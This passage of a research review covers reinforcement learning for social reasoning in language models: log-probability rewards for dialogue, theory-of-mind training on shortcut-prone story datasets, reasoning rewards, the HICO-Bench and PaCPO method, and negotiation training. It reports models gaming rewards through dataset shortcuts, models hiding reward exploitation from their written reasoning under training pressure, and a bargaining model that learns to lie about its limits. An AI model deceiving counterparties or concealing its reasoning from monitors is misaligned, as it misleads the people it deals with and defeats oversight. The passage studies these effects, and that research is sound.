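Most lines of dialogue are longer than that, so their probabilities are tiny. Even if a model gave each token of a 15-token reply a probability of 29%, the whole reply would have a probability of less than one in a hundred million. A thought that doubled this probability would barely raise VeriFree's reward, but it would raise the log-probability by 0.69, regardless of the reply's length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues confirmed this problem on long answers, where rewarding probability led to little or no progress and rewarding log-probability worked as well as supervised training.

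### Does thinking improve the prediction?

The method teaches a model to think, so it is disappointing that it works only as well as supervised training, which needs no thoughts. The table shows results from Kwiatkowski and colleagues for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that Gandhi and colleagues used for dialogue. Lengths are in tokens, and an empty thought contains about five tokens of formatting.

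| Training data | Log-probability, trained with thoughts | Log-probability, supervised without thoughts | Length of thoughts before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with short answers | −0.44 | −0.69 | 222, 381 |
| Mathematical proofs | −1.02 | −1.02 | 226, 5 |
| General requests, mostly with long answers | −0.89 | −0.89 | 84, 17 |

Thinking was clearly helpful when answers were short, but the model learned to stop thinking when they were long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter thoughts went with better predictions at the start of training, which probably pushed the model towards shorter thoughts. When they penalised short thoughts, the model kept thinking but its predictions got worse. They suggest that a model may be able to reason while it writes a long answer.

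Tang and colleagues did find that thinking helped on proofs, though they trained for about ten times as long. Most of the progress came from the supervised half of the method. When they removed that half and rewarded only the thoughts, the model learned more slowly and levelled off at a worse result.

The lines in DailyDialog are often a sentence or two long, which puts them between the short answers and the long ones. Gandhi and colleagues' improvement from −1.72 to −1.24 is large, and it may mean that thinking about the other speaker helps to predict a short reply. But they don't report how long the thoughts were after training, and the two models also differed in training algorithm and learning rate. Training a third model in the same way as the thinking one, but with an empty thought, would show how much of the gain came from thinking.

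Wang and colleagues also tried a log-probability reward on chatbot and Reddit conversations, and an LLM judge rated the results below those of their other methods. This is weak evidence against Gandhi and colleagues, because Wang's team left out the supervised term after finding training more stable without it. Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this term matters most when the text is long.

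The replies give some reason to think that the thoughts helped. In one conversation, a child is ill and the mother speaks next. The supervised model had her suggest that the child go to the doctor, apparently alone, while the thinking model had her call the doctor and promise to stay at home. In the conversation about a missing cat, the supervised model asked a question that the other speaker had already answered, while the thinking model expressed sympathy. These two examples don't show how common the improvement is, because the researchers selected them.

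### Thoughts that predict and thoughts people have

A thought can improve a prediction without resembling anything the speaker had in mind. For example, a model might learn that people in DailyDialog often end their turns with a question, and write "finish with a question" before every reply. If that makes the real lines more likely, training will reinforce it, even when the speaker is a mother thinking about her sick child. An insight into the speaker and a fact about the data set can earn the same reward, because both can make the real line more likely.

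Researchers have started to collect people's thoughts directly. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 language models about tasks of their own choosing. While chatting, participants wrote 10,174 private notes about why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply. One person sent a routine-looking request for help preparing for a trip. Their notes showed that they were an anxious, inexperienced traveller who found the chatbot's checklist generic but never told it so.

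Leading models had difficulty working out such thoughts from the conversation alone. When Jin and colleagues gave models the notes, the models' predictions of users' behaviour improved by 41.7% in relative terms. The notes therefore contain useful information that a model trained only on transcripts would struggle to recover. But they are not a complete record of what people think, because writing down a reason may change it and people can't report motives they aren't aware of.

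With these notes, a model can learn to copy human thoughts, at least for conversations with chatbots. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used them to train a user simulator that writes a private thought before each message, then applied reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks. They also tested how the choice of simulator affects how skilled a customer-service agent appears. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82–84% when leading commercial models played the users. With simulators trained for the purpose, including some from other teams, its success rate was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with real users. Phan and colleagues report that training on thoughts made their simulator more realistic, but training on real users' messages evidently helps too.

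None of these studies tests whether the thoughts a model learns to generate when rewarded only for prediction resemble the thoughts people report. Wang and colleagues suggest this comparison for future work, and data like that of Jin and colleagues would make it possible.

### A typical reply and a good one

A model that perfectly predicted what people say would also reproduce their mistakes. After expressing sympathy about the missing cat, the thinking model added, "I've got a cat too. She's very cute." People do say such things, but the remark turns the conversation to the speaker, which the Lend an Ear framework in the empathy study counts as a fault. Someone who has just lost a cat might well find it hurtful, and it would be untrue if a chatbot said it.

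A model trained on log-probability would also learn to write dismissive remarks, such as "we all wish things were different", as often as people do. A good judge would discourage them.

We can't tell from the annotators' ratings alone whether the trained models are good at conversation. Gandhi and colleagues asked them whether the model's reply or the line already in the transcript was more appropriate. The model's win rate was 49.75%, so its replies were about as appropriate as the lines people wrote for DailyDialog. That is impressive for such a small model, but matching those lines is a modest standard for comforting someone.

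How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A user simulator should reproduce people's impatience, vagueness and tactless remarks, because an assistant will encounter these. The methods in this section suit simulators well and could provide more realistic characters for training like RLVER's. An assistant, however, needs to do better than the average speaker. Developers could instead train it on conversations with skilled listeners, such as experienced counsellors, and reward thoughts that help predict what those listeners say. This would require no judge during training, but someone would have to decide beforehand whose replies were worth predicting.

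## Theory-of-mind questions: right answers without sound reasoning

Some questions about other people's minds have known answers. In a false-belief test, which psychologists use with children, someone leaves a room, an object moves while they are away, and the child is asked where they will look for it when they come back. The answer follows from the story, so a program can check whether a model gets it right. RLVR therefore seems to offer a way to train theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel) without a judge or a simulated user.

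Several groups have tried this since 2025. Scores rose steeply, but the models' reasoning often didn't improve with them.

### A pumpkin in one of two places

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how models they trained answered a question about this story. Emily and Ava are in the dining room, where there is a pumpkin in a basket. Ava leaves for the study, then Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. Where does Emily think Ava will look for it? The answer is the basket, because Emily knows that Ava didn't see the move.

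A model with 3 billion parameters answered "basket", but its reasoning wrongly claimed that the story never mentions the pumpkin being moved. A model with 7 billion parameters answered "bottle". Its reasoning covered who had seen what but got the order of events wrong. Because "basket" is correct, a reward for the final answer gives full marks to the first model and none to the second, even though the second model's reasoning was more careful.

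Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at this question. Two reason soundly, one overlooks the move but still answers correctly, and one mixes up the order and answers incorrectly. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. Training therefore reinforces the attempt that overlooked the move as strongly as each of the two that reasoned soundly.

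More stories can correct this. In the table, Ava leaves before the move in half of the stories and watches it in the other half.

| How the model gets its answer | Reward if Ava leaves (basket) | Reward if Ava watches (bottle) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what Ava saw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlooks the move | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Assumes Ava knows where the pumpkin is | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

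If the two versions of the story are equally common, unsound reasoning that overlooks the move earns the full reward half the time. Sound reasoning earns it every time, so training should favour it in the long run. If Ava left in 90% of the stories, overlooking the move would earn an average of 0.9, and sound reasoning would have a much smaller advantage. A model could also earn 1 on both versions by checking only whether the sentence about leaving comes before the sentence about moving. This would fail on a story in which Ava leaves but sees the move when she looks back through the window.

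### Better scores, shorter thoughts

Lu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions. Most came from stories in the style of Hi-ToM, a benchmark of script-generated stories in which five people walk in and out of rooms and move objects. The rest came from ExploreToM, which uses a search program to build stories that are difficult for language models. They trained the models using GRPO, with rewards for the right answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in marked sections. For comparison, they also gave each model supervised training on the correct answers alone, without any reasoning. The table shows the results on Hi-ToM.

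| Parameters | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 3 billion | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| 7 billion | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| 7 billion, long-text version | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

After reinforcement learning, even the smallest model scored higher than GPT-4o, which got 69.0%. But the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer now wrote far less before answering, which Lu and colleagues call reasoning collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter.

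In one example, a tomato starts in a red envelope. Ella leaves the room first. The others then leave one at a time, some moving the tomato before they go, and William, the last to leave, puts it back in the red envelope. Afterwards, Benjamin privately tells Ella that it is in a bathtub. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, because Ella last saw it there and Gracie doesn't know about the private conversation. The smallest model answered correctly, but in the space for its thoughts it wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. A model that assumed everyone always knows where the tomato is would also have been right, because William had put it back.

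The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing long thoughts, and their reasoning seems to have improved. GPT-4.1 rated the long-text version's thoughts at 0.52 out of 1 before training and 0.72 after. The 3-billion-parameter model's thoughts got shorter, but their rating also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60, so "collapse" describes the two smallest models better than this one. GPT-4.1 had the correct answer while rating, which may have made any thought that reached that answer look sounder.

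Good reasoning and correct answers didn't always go together. On questions as complicated as the one about the tomato, DeepSeek-V3 got the highest rating for its reasoning, 0.83, but answered only 59% correctly, while the long-text model answered 94.5% correctly.

The supervised models did better on Hi-ToM at every size without learning to write any reasoning, so these questions evidently don't require it. However, supervised training reduced the models' scores on school mathematics almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

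### Skills that didn't transfer

If a model has learned to work out what people believe, it should also do better on unfamiliar questions about belief. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on every combination of three datasets, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, using 900 examples from each. In FANToM, people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The untrained model, like the trained ones, reasoned before answering.

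| Test | Untrained | Trained on Hi-ToM | Trained on FANToM | Trained on ExploreToM | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4 | 82.9 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 81.2 |
| FANToM | 27.0 | 18.5 | 91.5 | 14.5 | 92.0 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| FANToM lists | 43.0 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the kinds of question it had trained on and hardly at all on the others. None of the models was trained on OpenToM, a set of stories about moved objects, or on the FANToM list questions, which use the same conversations as the ordinary FANToM questions but require naming everyone who knows a certain fact. A model that answered more than 90% of the ordinary questions correctly was no better at the list questions.

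The jump from 27.0% to 91.5% on FANToM also looks less impressive when compared with chance. Sarangi and Salam describe the task as a choice between two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. If the untrained model's errors were wrong choices and not badly formatted answers, it could have reached 73% by switching every answer.

The paper's most striking result concerns a question's order, the number of minds nested in it. "Where does Ella think the tomato is?" is first-order, and the question about Gracie is fourth-order. The untrained model got 66% of first-order questions right and 34% of fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it got 73% of first-order questions right and 94% of fourth-order ones, which it had never seen. Training only on fourth-order questions cut its first-order score to 35%. A model that was working through nested beliefs should find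 fourth-order questions harder than first-order ones.

The structure of the stories may explain this. If people leave a room one at a time, the answer to a nested question is where the object was when the first of the people named left. A question that names four of the five people will usually include the first to leave, so the answer is often the same regardless of which four it names or their order. A first-order question can be about any of the five, so the model has to keep tracking the object. Some Hi-ToM stories have several such episodes, so this can't be the whole explanation.

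### Better training stories

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such patterns systematically. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for answering the questions in a data set, then had a program apply each rule to other questions in the set. They flagged the data set if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as an answer's length were too closely associated with its being correct.

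Four of the eight sets failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi, the source of the pumpkin story. On Hi-ToM, a single rule, based on where the object was when a certain person left, answered 95% of all questions correctly and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. ExploreToM also has a simpler flaw, because always answering "yes" would get about 85% of its yes-or-no questions right. Lu and colleagues, who left those questions out of their training data, found that the correct answer was "yes" for 22% of all ExploreToM questions and "no" for only 4%.

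Both 2025 studies had used only training sets that failed this audit. Zhong and colleagues got a similar result when they did the same. Training on ExploreToM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on that set from 62% to about 95%, but lowered its Hi-ToM score from 44% to about 35%. They then trained the same model on OpenToM, which had passed the audit.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
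|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

This time, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did better than supervised training, and some of the improvement carried over to the two sets the model had not trained on. Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM. When small changes to the stories reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", the supervised model's accuracy fell by 17 points and the reinforcement learning model's by 8.

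The title of Sarangi and Salam's paper is therefore too sweeping. Small models can learn something transferable from RLVR if the stories don't allow an easier solution. But the gain on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations, was only 2.9 points, and ExploreToM is one of the sets that failed the audit. A set can also pass the audit because nobody has found its shortcut yet. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts.

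### Why mathematics constrains reasoning more

A faulty method will rarely arrive at 77, because a sum can have any number as its answer, but it can easily pick the right place for the pumpkin when there are only two. Adding more options only partly helps. Hi-ToM questions have 15 options, so guessing succeeds about 7% of the time, but the rule that Zhong and colleagues found still answers 95% correctly.

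Templates are therefore a bigger problem than guessing. When a script generates thousands of stories from one template, a single rule can give the right answer for nearly all of them. Competition mathematics problems vary more, so a trick that solves one seldom works on others.

Mathematics also has rules for checking the steps. Anyone can verify that 2 + 3 + 5 is 10, but no such rule exists for "Ava will be hurt that Emily didn't ask her first". In a scripted story, a program could check a step such as "Ava had already left", because the script records who was in the room. But Zhong and colleagues found that questions about tracking who saw what are especially prone to shortcuts, while questions about people's intentions are more robust. So the steps that a program can check most easily tend to come from stories where a model can most easily reach the right answer by a shortcut.

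Theory-of-mind questions differ from mathematics problems only in degree. Ordinary RLVR doesn't check the steps in mathematics either, and two mistakes can cancel out, as they did in the sum of the primes. A multiple-choice or yes-or-no mathematics problem is as easy to guess as the pumpkin's location. Training on mathematics isn't guaranteed to transfer either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites research showing that RLVR on mathematics carries over to other subjects better than supervised training does, but that the benefits are uneven.

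### Rewarding the steps

If correct answers don't ensure sound reasoning, developers can reward the reasoning as well. The most detailed attempt is by Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*. They wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and indirect language, and used 700 of them to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the answer, the reward covered three aspects of the reasoning:

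- **Structure.** GPT-4o judged whether the model first noted the social cues, then interpreted them, then considered people's goals, and only then chose a response.
- **Content.** A reward model scored whether each stage was accurate and based on the story.
- **Length.** A formula penalised repetition and thoughts that were too short or too long.

To train the reward model for content, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 write reference reasoning for each question. They then compared the policy's attempts with these references to create pairs of better and worse reasoning. The reward model agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs.

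However, o3 had the correct answer before it wrote the reasoning. Without the answer, it got fewer than half of the held-out questions right. It may therefore have produced plausible justifications for answers it would not have reached itself, which is the habit Wu and colleagues want to train out of their models.

| Qwen3-8B | Average of eight tests | The researchers' hard questions | Everyday situations (SocialIQA) |
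|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 39.8% | 77.3% |
| Rewarded for answers only | 70.0% | 50.4% | 77.7% |
| Rewarded for answers and reasoning | 72.7% | 62.8% | 77.5% |

Most of the average gain came from rewarding answers. Rewarding the reasoning added 12 points on the hard questions, though the test had only 100 of them, and it added nothing on everyday situations. It helped the smaller model more, raising its average from 63.3% to 68.8%.

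Two other projects use different scorers. *ZenGen* (2026) uses RLVR for questions with an answer key. For open-ended questions without one, it has a language model judge the reasoning, concentrating on what people believe and know. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) partly rewards the model for how many different theory-of-mind keywords its reasoning contains, up to a limit. A model can earn that reward by using words such as "believes" and "intends", even if it is wrong about what people believe or intend. The paper gives the reward a low weight to discourage keyword stuffing.

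It is unclear whether any of this makes a model better at conversation. All eight of Wu and colleagues' tests are multiple-choice, and the options can help a model find the answer. In one question, a robot called Grimmo, who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human, spins on the spot with its arms out. The model has to choose whether Grimmo is imitating a cloud, a planet, a dancer or a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. DeepSeek-R1 found the correct answer, the mushroom, by ruling out the other three, but few people would have thought of it unprompted. A test question also specifies whose mind to think about, whereas in a conversation with a bereaved colleague, the model has to notice for itself that there is something they haven't said.

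These four training studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The contrast between Lu and colleagues' smallest and largest models suggests that larger models might learn more from the same questions, but they might instead just find the shortcuts sooner.

### Written reasoning and the actual computation

A model's answer may not come from its written reasoning, even when that reasoning is sound. Lu and colleagues' supervised 7-billion-parameter model answered 94% of fourth-order questions correctly without writing any reasoning, so a model of that size can evidently compute the answers internally. A model can also reason correctly and then choose the wrong option, which happened in about 15% of the errors that Zhong and colleagues examined in their model.

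Both teams tested whether the thoughts were useful by giving them to another model. With the long-text model's thoughts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. When Lu and colleagues removed the concluding sentence, accuracy still reached 77.3%. This shows that the thoughts contain useful information, but not that the model that wrote them used it. Removing the conclusion also doesn't always hide the answer. In the tomato example, the model writes several times before the end that Ella believes the tomato is in the red envelope. A better test would change one step, for instance to say that Ava saw the pumpkin move, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

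This problem may grow as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. Both papers are about AI systems in general, not theory of mind. If models also do more of their social reasoning without writing it down, a reward for written steps will affect less and less of the reasoning that determines the answer.

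Rewarding the written steps can make them less informative. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that models put under too much training pressure on their chains of thought kept exploiting flaws in the reward, but their reasoning no longer showed it. This makes one of Wu and colleagues' results hard to interpret. The model rewarded only for answers often referred to the multiple-choice options more than five times while it was supposed to be noting the social cues. The model that was also rewarded for its reasoning hardly mentioned the options until the final stage. It may have stopped relying on them or only stopped writing about them. Asking the same questions without any options would help to tell which.

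## HICO-Bench: social tasks with outcomes a program can check

A program can mark theory-of-mind questions, but a model can answer them without talking to anyone. Some conversations also have outcomes a program can check. When two people have to agree on a plan and each knows something the other doesn't, they need to talk, and afterwards a program can compare the plan with both people's circumstances. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 everyday tasks of this kind for *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* and published them in October 2026 as HICO-Bench (hidden information and checkable outcomes).

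### Maya, Leo and the client pitch

In one task, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Both know that the pitch is tomorrow at ten, that Maya is supposed to give it, and that Leo may step in only if she can't be there. Only Maya knows whether she can attend and what help she wants. In one version, she can attend and just wants Leo to review her budget slide. In the other, she can't attend, so Leo has to present. If Leo offers to take over without asking, he sounds supportive in both versions but is wrong in the first.

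Two language models play Maya and Leo and talk freely, taking turns. When they finish, each separately fills in a form recording whether they agreed on a plan, found that no plan would work, or need to refer the matter to someone with more authority. The form also records the terms, such as who presents and what Leo will do.

A program then makes the first of two checks, which Kang and colleagues call Feasibility. It checks that the two forms match, that the outcome is the right kind, and that the terms satisfy both people's private conditions. Any plan that meets these requirements passes, so two people arranging a 20-minute celebration, for example, can choose any slot when both are free.

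For the second check, Integrity, an LLM judge reads the conversation and both forms and looks for four faults:

- a factual error that nobody corrects, such as claiming authority one doesn't have;
- going round in circles;
- a form that contradicts what the two people said;
- formatting meant for the form that leaks into the conversation.

One conversation between two characters called Finley and Harper shows why checking the forms alone isn't enough. They want to use the same table at times that don't overlap. The model playing Finley falsely claimed that the times did overlap, and Harper accepted this, but both then filled in their forms correctly, so the program found no errors.

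Every task has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both, so a model that makes the same offer every time will fail at least one version. The pairing serves the same purpose as balancing the pumpkin stories between those in which Ava leaves and those in which she watches.

The other tasks include splitting a $240 bill for a fence, settling how many crates of apples to sell, and deciding whether a consultant may approve an extra hour of work. In a trial on 12 of these tasks, 10% of Qwen3-8B's plans passed the program's check when the two sides filled in their forms without talking, and 60% passed when they talked first. When both sides knew all the private facts but couldn't talk, 42% passed, so besides sharing facts, the conversation helped them settle on one of several workable plans.

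### High ratings and failed plans

Kang and colleagues tested thirteen models on 240 tasks each, always with Qwen3-8B as the partner. They also had a judge, Qwen3.8-Max, rate the conversations on Sotopia's scales. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Goal rating, 0 to 10 | Relationship rating, −5 to 5 | Passed program's check | Passed judge's check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
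| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 2.15 | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 2.68 | 62.1% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 2.38 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.62 | 3.10 | 72.5% | 69.6% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 1.99 | 81.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 2.17 | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 2.22 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% |

The judge gave twelve of the thirteen models an average score above 9 out of 10 for achieving their goals, but they passed both checks on 50% to 82.5% of tasks. Of the 2,806 conversations that the judge rated at least 8 for goals, 1,010 (36%) failed at least one check. The failure rate among these conversations was 17% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 70% for Qwen3-8B.

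The 36% combines both checks, so we can't tell from it how often the program rejected a highly rated plan. Qwen3.8-Max gave the overall ratings and also made the second check. In some of the failures, therefore, the same model rated a conversation highly and then found a fault when told to look for particular ones and quote the evidence. This suggests that a model judges more strictly when asked specific questions than when asked for a general score.

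Ratings did much better in *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games whose rules decide the outcome. A judge using Sotopia's scales agreed with the games' results in 92.5% of comparisons between two players. It probably helps that a game's transcript often makes it plain who is winning, and comparing two players may also be easier than judging whether a plan is acceptable. Ratings also rank the models on HICO-Bench fairly well. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between goal ratings and the share of tasks on which a model passed both checks is about 0.78. Such a judge is good enough to compare models, but a reward has to distinguish the failures among conversations that all sound successful, and the ratings missed many of those failures on HICO-Bench.

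### Credit from the other version

The checks run only at the end of a conversation, so credit assignment is a problem here, as it is in Sotopia. Kang and colleagues' training method, Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), uses the two versions of each task to solve this problem.

The reward for a whole conversation is 0.8 for passing the program's check plus 0.2 for passing the judge's. PaCPO divides this reward among the turns. The model being trained, here playing Leo, holds one conversation in each version. After each of its turns, the software asks it, outside the conversation, what plan it would write down if the conversation ended now. The program tests both tentative plans against both versions and keeps a running score for each conversation:

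running score = 0.25 × own fit + 0.10 × (own fit − other fit)

Own fit is 1 if the plan suits the version it comes from, and 0 otherwise. Other fit is 1 if the plan from the other conversation would suit this version. The second part of the formula counts only once the deciding fact is available to Leo in both conversations. A language model reads the transcripts and marks where Maya reveals the fact.

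A turn's reward is the amount it adds to the running score. The last turn, in which Leo fills in the form, gets the reward for the whole conversation minus the running score so far. Suppose Leo asks Maya whether she can make it, responds to her answer, then fills in the form and passes both checks.

| Version | Plan after turn 1 | Score | Plan after turn 2 | Score | Rewards for turns 1, 2 and 3 |
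|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya can attend | Maya presents (fits) | 0.25 | Maya presents (fits) | 0.35 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 |
| Maya can't attend | Maya presents (doesn't fit) | 0 | Leo presents (fits) | 0.35 | 0, 0.35, 0.65 |

After the first turn, Leo hasn't heard Maya's answer, so he assumes in both versions that she will present. The assumption happens to be right in one version and earns 0.25 there. After the second turn, he has a different plan in each version, and each plan fits only its own version, so both conversations have a score of 0.35.

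The software waits for the deciding fact because any earlier difference between the two plans would be luck. Otherwise, if Leo guessed right both times before asking, the formula would give him credit for understanding Maya.

In both versions the rewards add up to 1, the same as without PaCPO. So a model can't earn more by adding turns, as it could under SocialRL, which rewards each turn separately. If Leo settled on the right plan with Maya and then wrote down a wrong one, he would fail both checks, because his form would match neither hers nor the conversation. His total would be 0, and the last turn would get −0.35, which cancels the 0.35 he had earned in earlier turns.

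When the reward arrives still matters, even though the total is the same. With the paper's settings, a surprise that comes 50 of the model's own tokens later has less than 8% of the weight of an immediate one, so the model learns more from a reward that arrives close to the words that earned it. PaCPO's reward can still come a turn late, because the software asks for the plan before Maya replies. In the second version, Leo's question therefore earns nothing, and the reward goes to the turn after her answer.

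### A small gain, mostly in the judged part

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several methods, using 384 conversations for each.

| Training | Passed program's check | Passed judge's check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| PPO | 50.0% | 33.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 31.3% | 26.3% |
| PaCPO | 52.9% | 35.4% | 28.3% |

PaCPO passed both checks on 68 of the 240 tasks, GRPO on 63 and the untrained model on 49. The improvement over the untrained model is probably real, since it also appeared when two copies of the same model talked to each other, where the average over three repeats rose from 21.9% to 28.3%. PaCPO's lead over PPO in that setting was about one percentage point. Each method had only one training run, and PaCPO's five-task lead over GRPO could easily be luck.

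The same caution applies to the experiments that removed parts of PaCPO. Comparing two plans from the same version, moving the credit to random turns, or not waiting for the deciding fact each lowered the result by five or six tasks. The theory predicts a drop in each case, but none of the drops is large enough to show that the paired versions caused the improvement.

The share of plans that passed the program's check rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of conversations that passed the judge's check rose by 9.6. Most of the gain therefore came on the judge's check, which carried only a fifth of the reward but had more room for improvement. A model could do better on this check by avoiding repetition and stray formatting, without understanding its partner any better. Nearly half of the 19 additional successes came from tasks about agreeing on a quantity, such as the crates of apples.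 On tasks about dividing money or goods, success stayed at 17.5%, although 77.5% of the trained model's plans passed the program's check.

The training judge was a smaller model from the same family as the test judge, so the trained model may have learned some preferences that the two judges share. Kimi-K3, a judge from another company, agreed with the test judge on 90% of 240 verdicts (a kappa of 0.78) and was more lenient in all 24 disagreements.

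Two expert annotators also reviewed 48 conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Their verdicts matched the program's every time, which confirms that it applies the written conditions correctly. They matched the judge's 82% of the time. If the annotators and the judge each passed about 30% of conversations, as the judge did in the comparison with Kimi-K3, kappa would be about 0.58. The annotators also compared pairs of conversations to decide which model had helped its partner more adequately. They chose PaCPO's model in 8 pairs and the untrained model in 5, and found the two similar in 3 and both inadequate in 8. This is too few pairs to show that people would notice the improvement.

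Other approaches worked about as well or much better. Qwen3-8B passed 25.8% of the tasks after learning to copy 209 successful conversations by another model, and 31.7% after further training with PaCPO. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed more than 80% without any of this training.

### Bargains with known limits

Checkable rewards have produced much larger gains in bargaining, where each side's interests are simple numbers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a simulated seller. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost. If they make a deal, the buyer's reward is

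reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

The reward is 0 if there is no deal and −1 if the buyer offers more than the budget. If the cost is above the budget, no good deal exists, so the buyer should walk away.

In one example, the buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne, and the seller's cost is $23.24. The untrained model, as the buyer, offered $50, then truthfully told the seller that its maximum was $56, and paid that, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then to $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher." It got the cologne at that price, for a reward of 0.79. It could have paid $26 more, but the reward formula contains only prices, so the false statement did not lower its reward.

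The trained model's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. It first learned to make very low offers, which led to deadlock, then to concede a little, and finally to keep the seller talking. With a seller who begged for a better price, its reward was 0.70 and GPT-5.4's was 0.38. The paper attributes the other models' poor results with this seller to "artificial empathy". *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on sellers with several buyers, attributes such concessions to training for politeness and cooperation. The complaint is reasonable for a company that wants a tough purchasing agent, but many people would think well of a buyer who went easier on someone desperate, and doing so lowers the reward.

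*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how such training affects honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B using its own profit from simulated trades as the reward. A judge that knew both sides' true price limits rated the model's truthfulness about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the gap between the two limits and lowered its honesty rating by 0.35. Training the seller lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72. In one of the seller's runs, the average price rose above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together were worse off than before training.

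These results come from one small model that didn't reason before replying. A second judge ranked the experiments almost identically for honesty, but the only human annotator, an author of the paper, checked just 20 trades. Some of the harm also didn't depend on words, because the trained seller still got higher prices when the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, though it closed far fewer deals. The trained buyer's advantage nearly disappeared in the same test.

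A different formula can encourage a different kind of bargaining. In CaSiNo, two campers divide three units of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each camper's favourite item is worth 5 points a unit, the next 4 and the last 3. A camper who walks away gets 5 points. Kang and colleagues, who also trained models on this task, scored a deal by multiplying the two campers' gains above 5 and dividing by the highest possible product.

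Suppose one camper most wants food and the other most wants firewood, and both rank water second. If each takes all of their favourite item and they split the water two to one, they get 23 and 19 points. The product of their gains, 18 × 14 = 252, is the highest possible, so the deal scores 1. If they mostly ignore these preferences and end up with 19 and 15 points, the product is 14 × 10 = 140 and the deal scores 0.56. A deal that leaves either camper with no gain scores 0, however much the other gains. PaCPO raised the average score from 27% to 49%, and PPO raised it to 46%.

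HICO-Bench's own tasks also reduce this incentive. Any number of apple crates that both sides can accept earns the full reward, so the model gains nothing by pushing for more.

### Customer service and hidden roles

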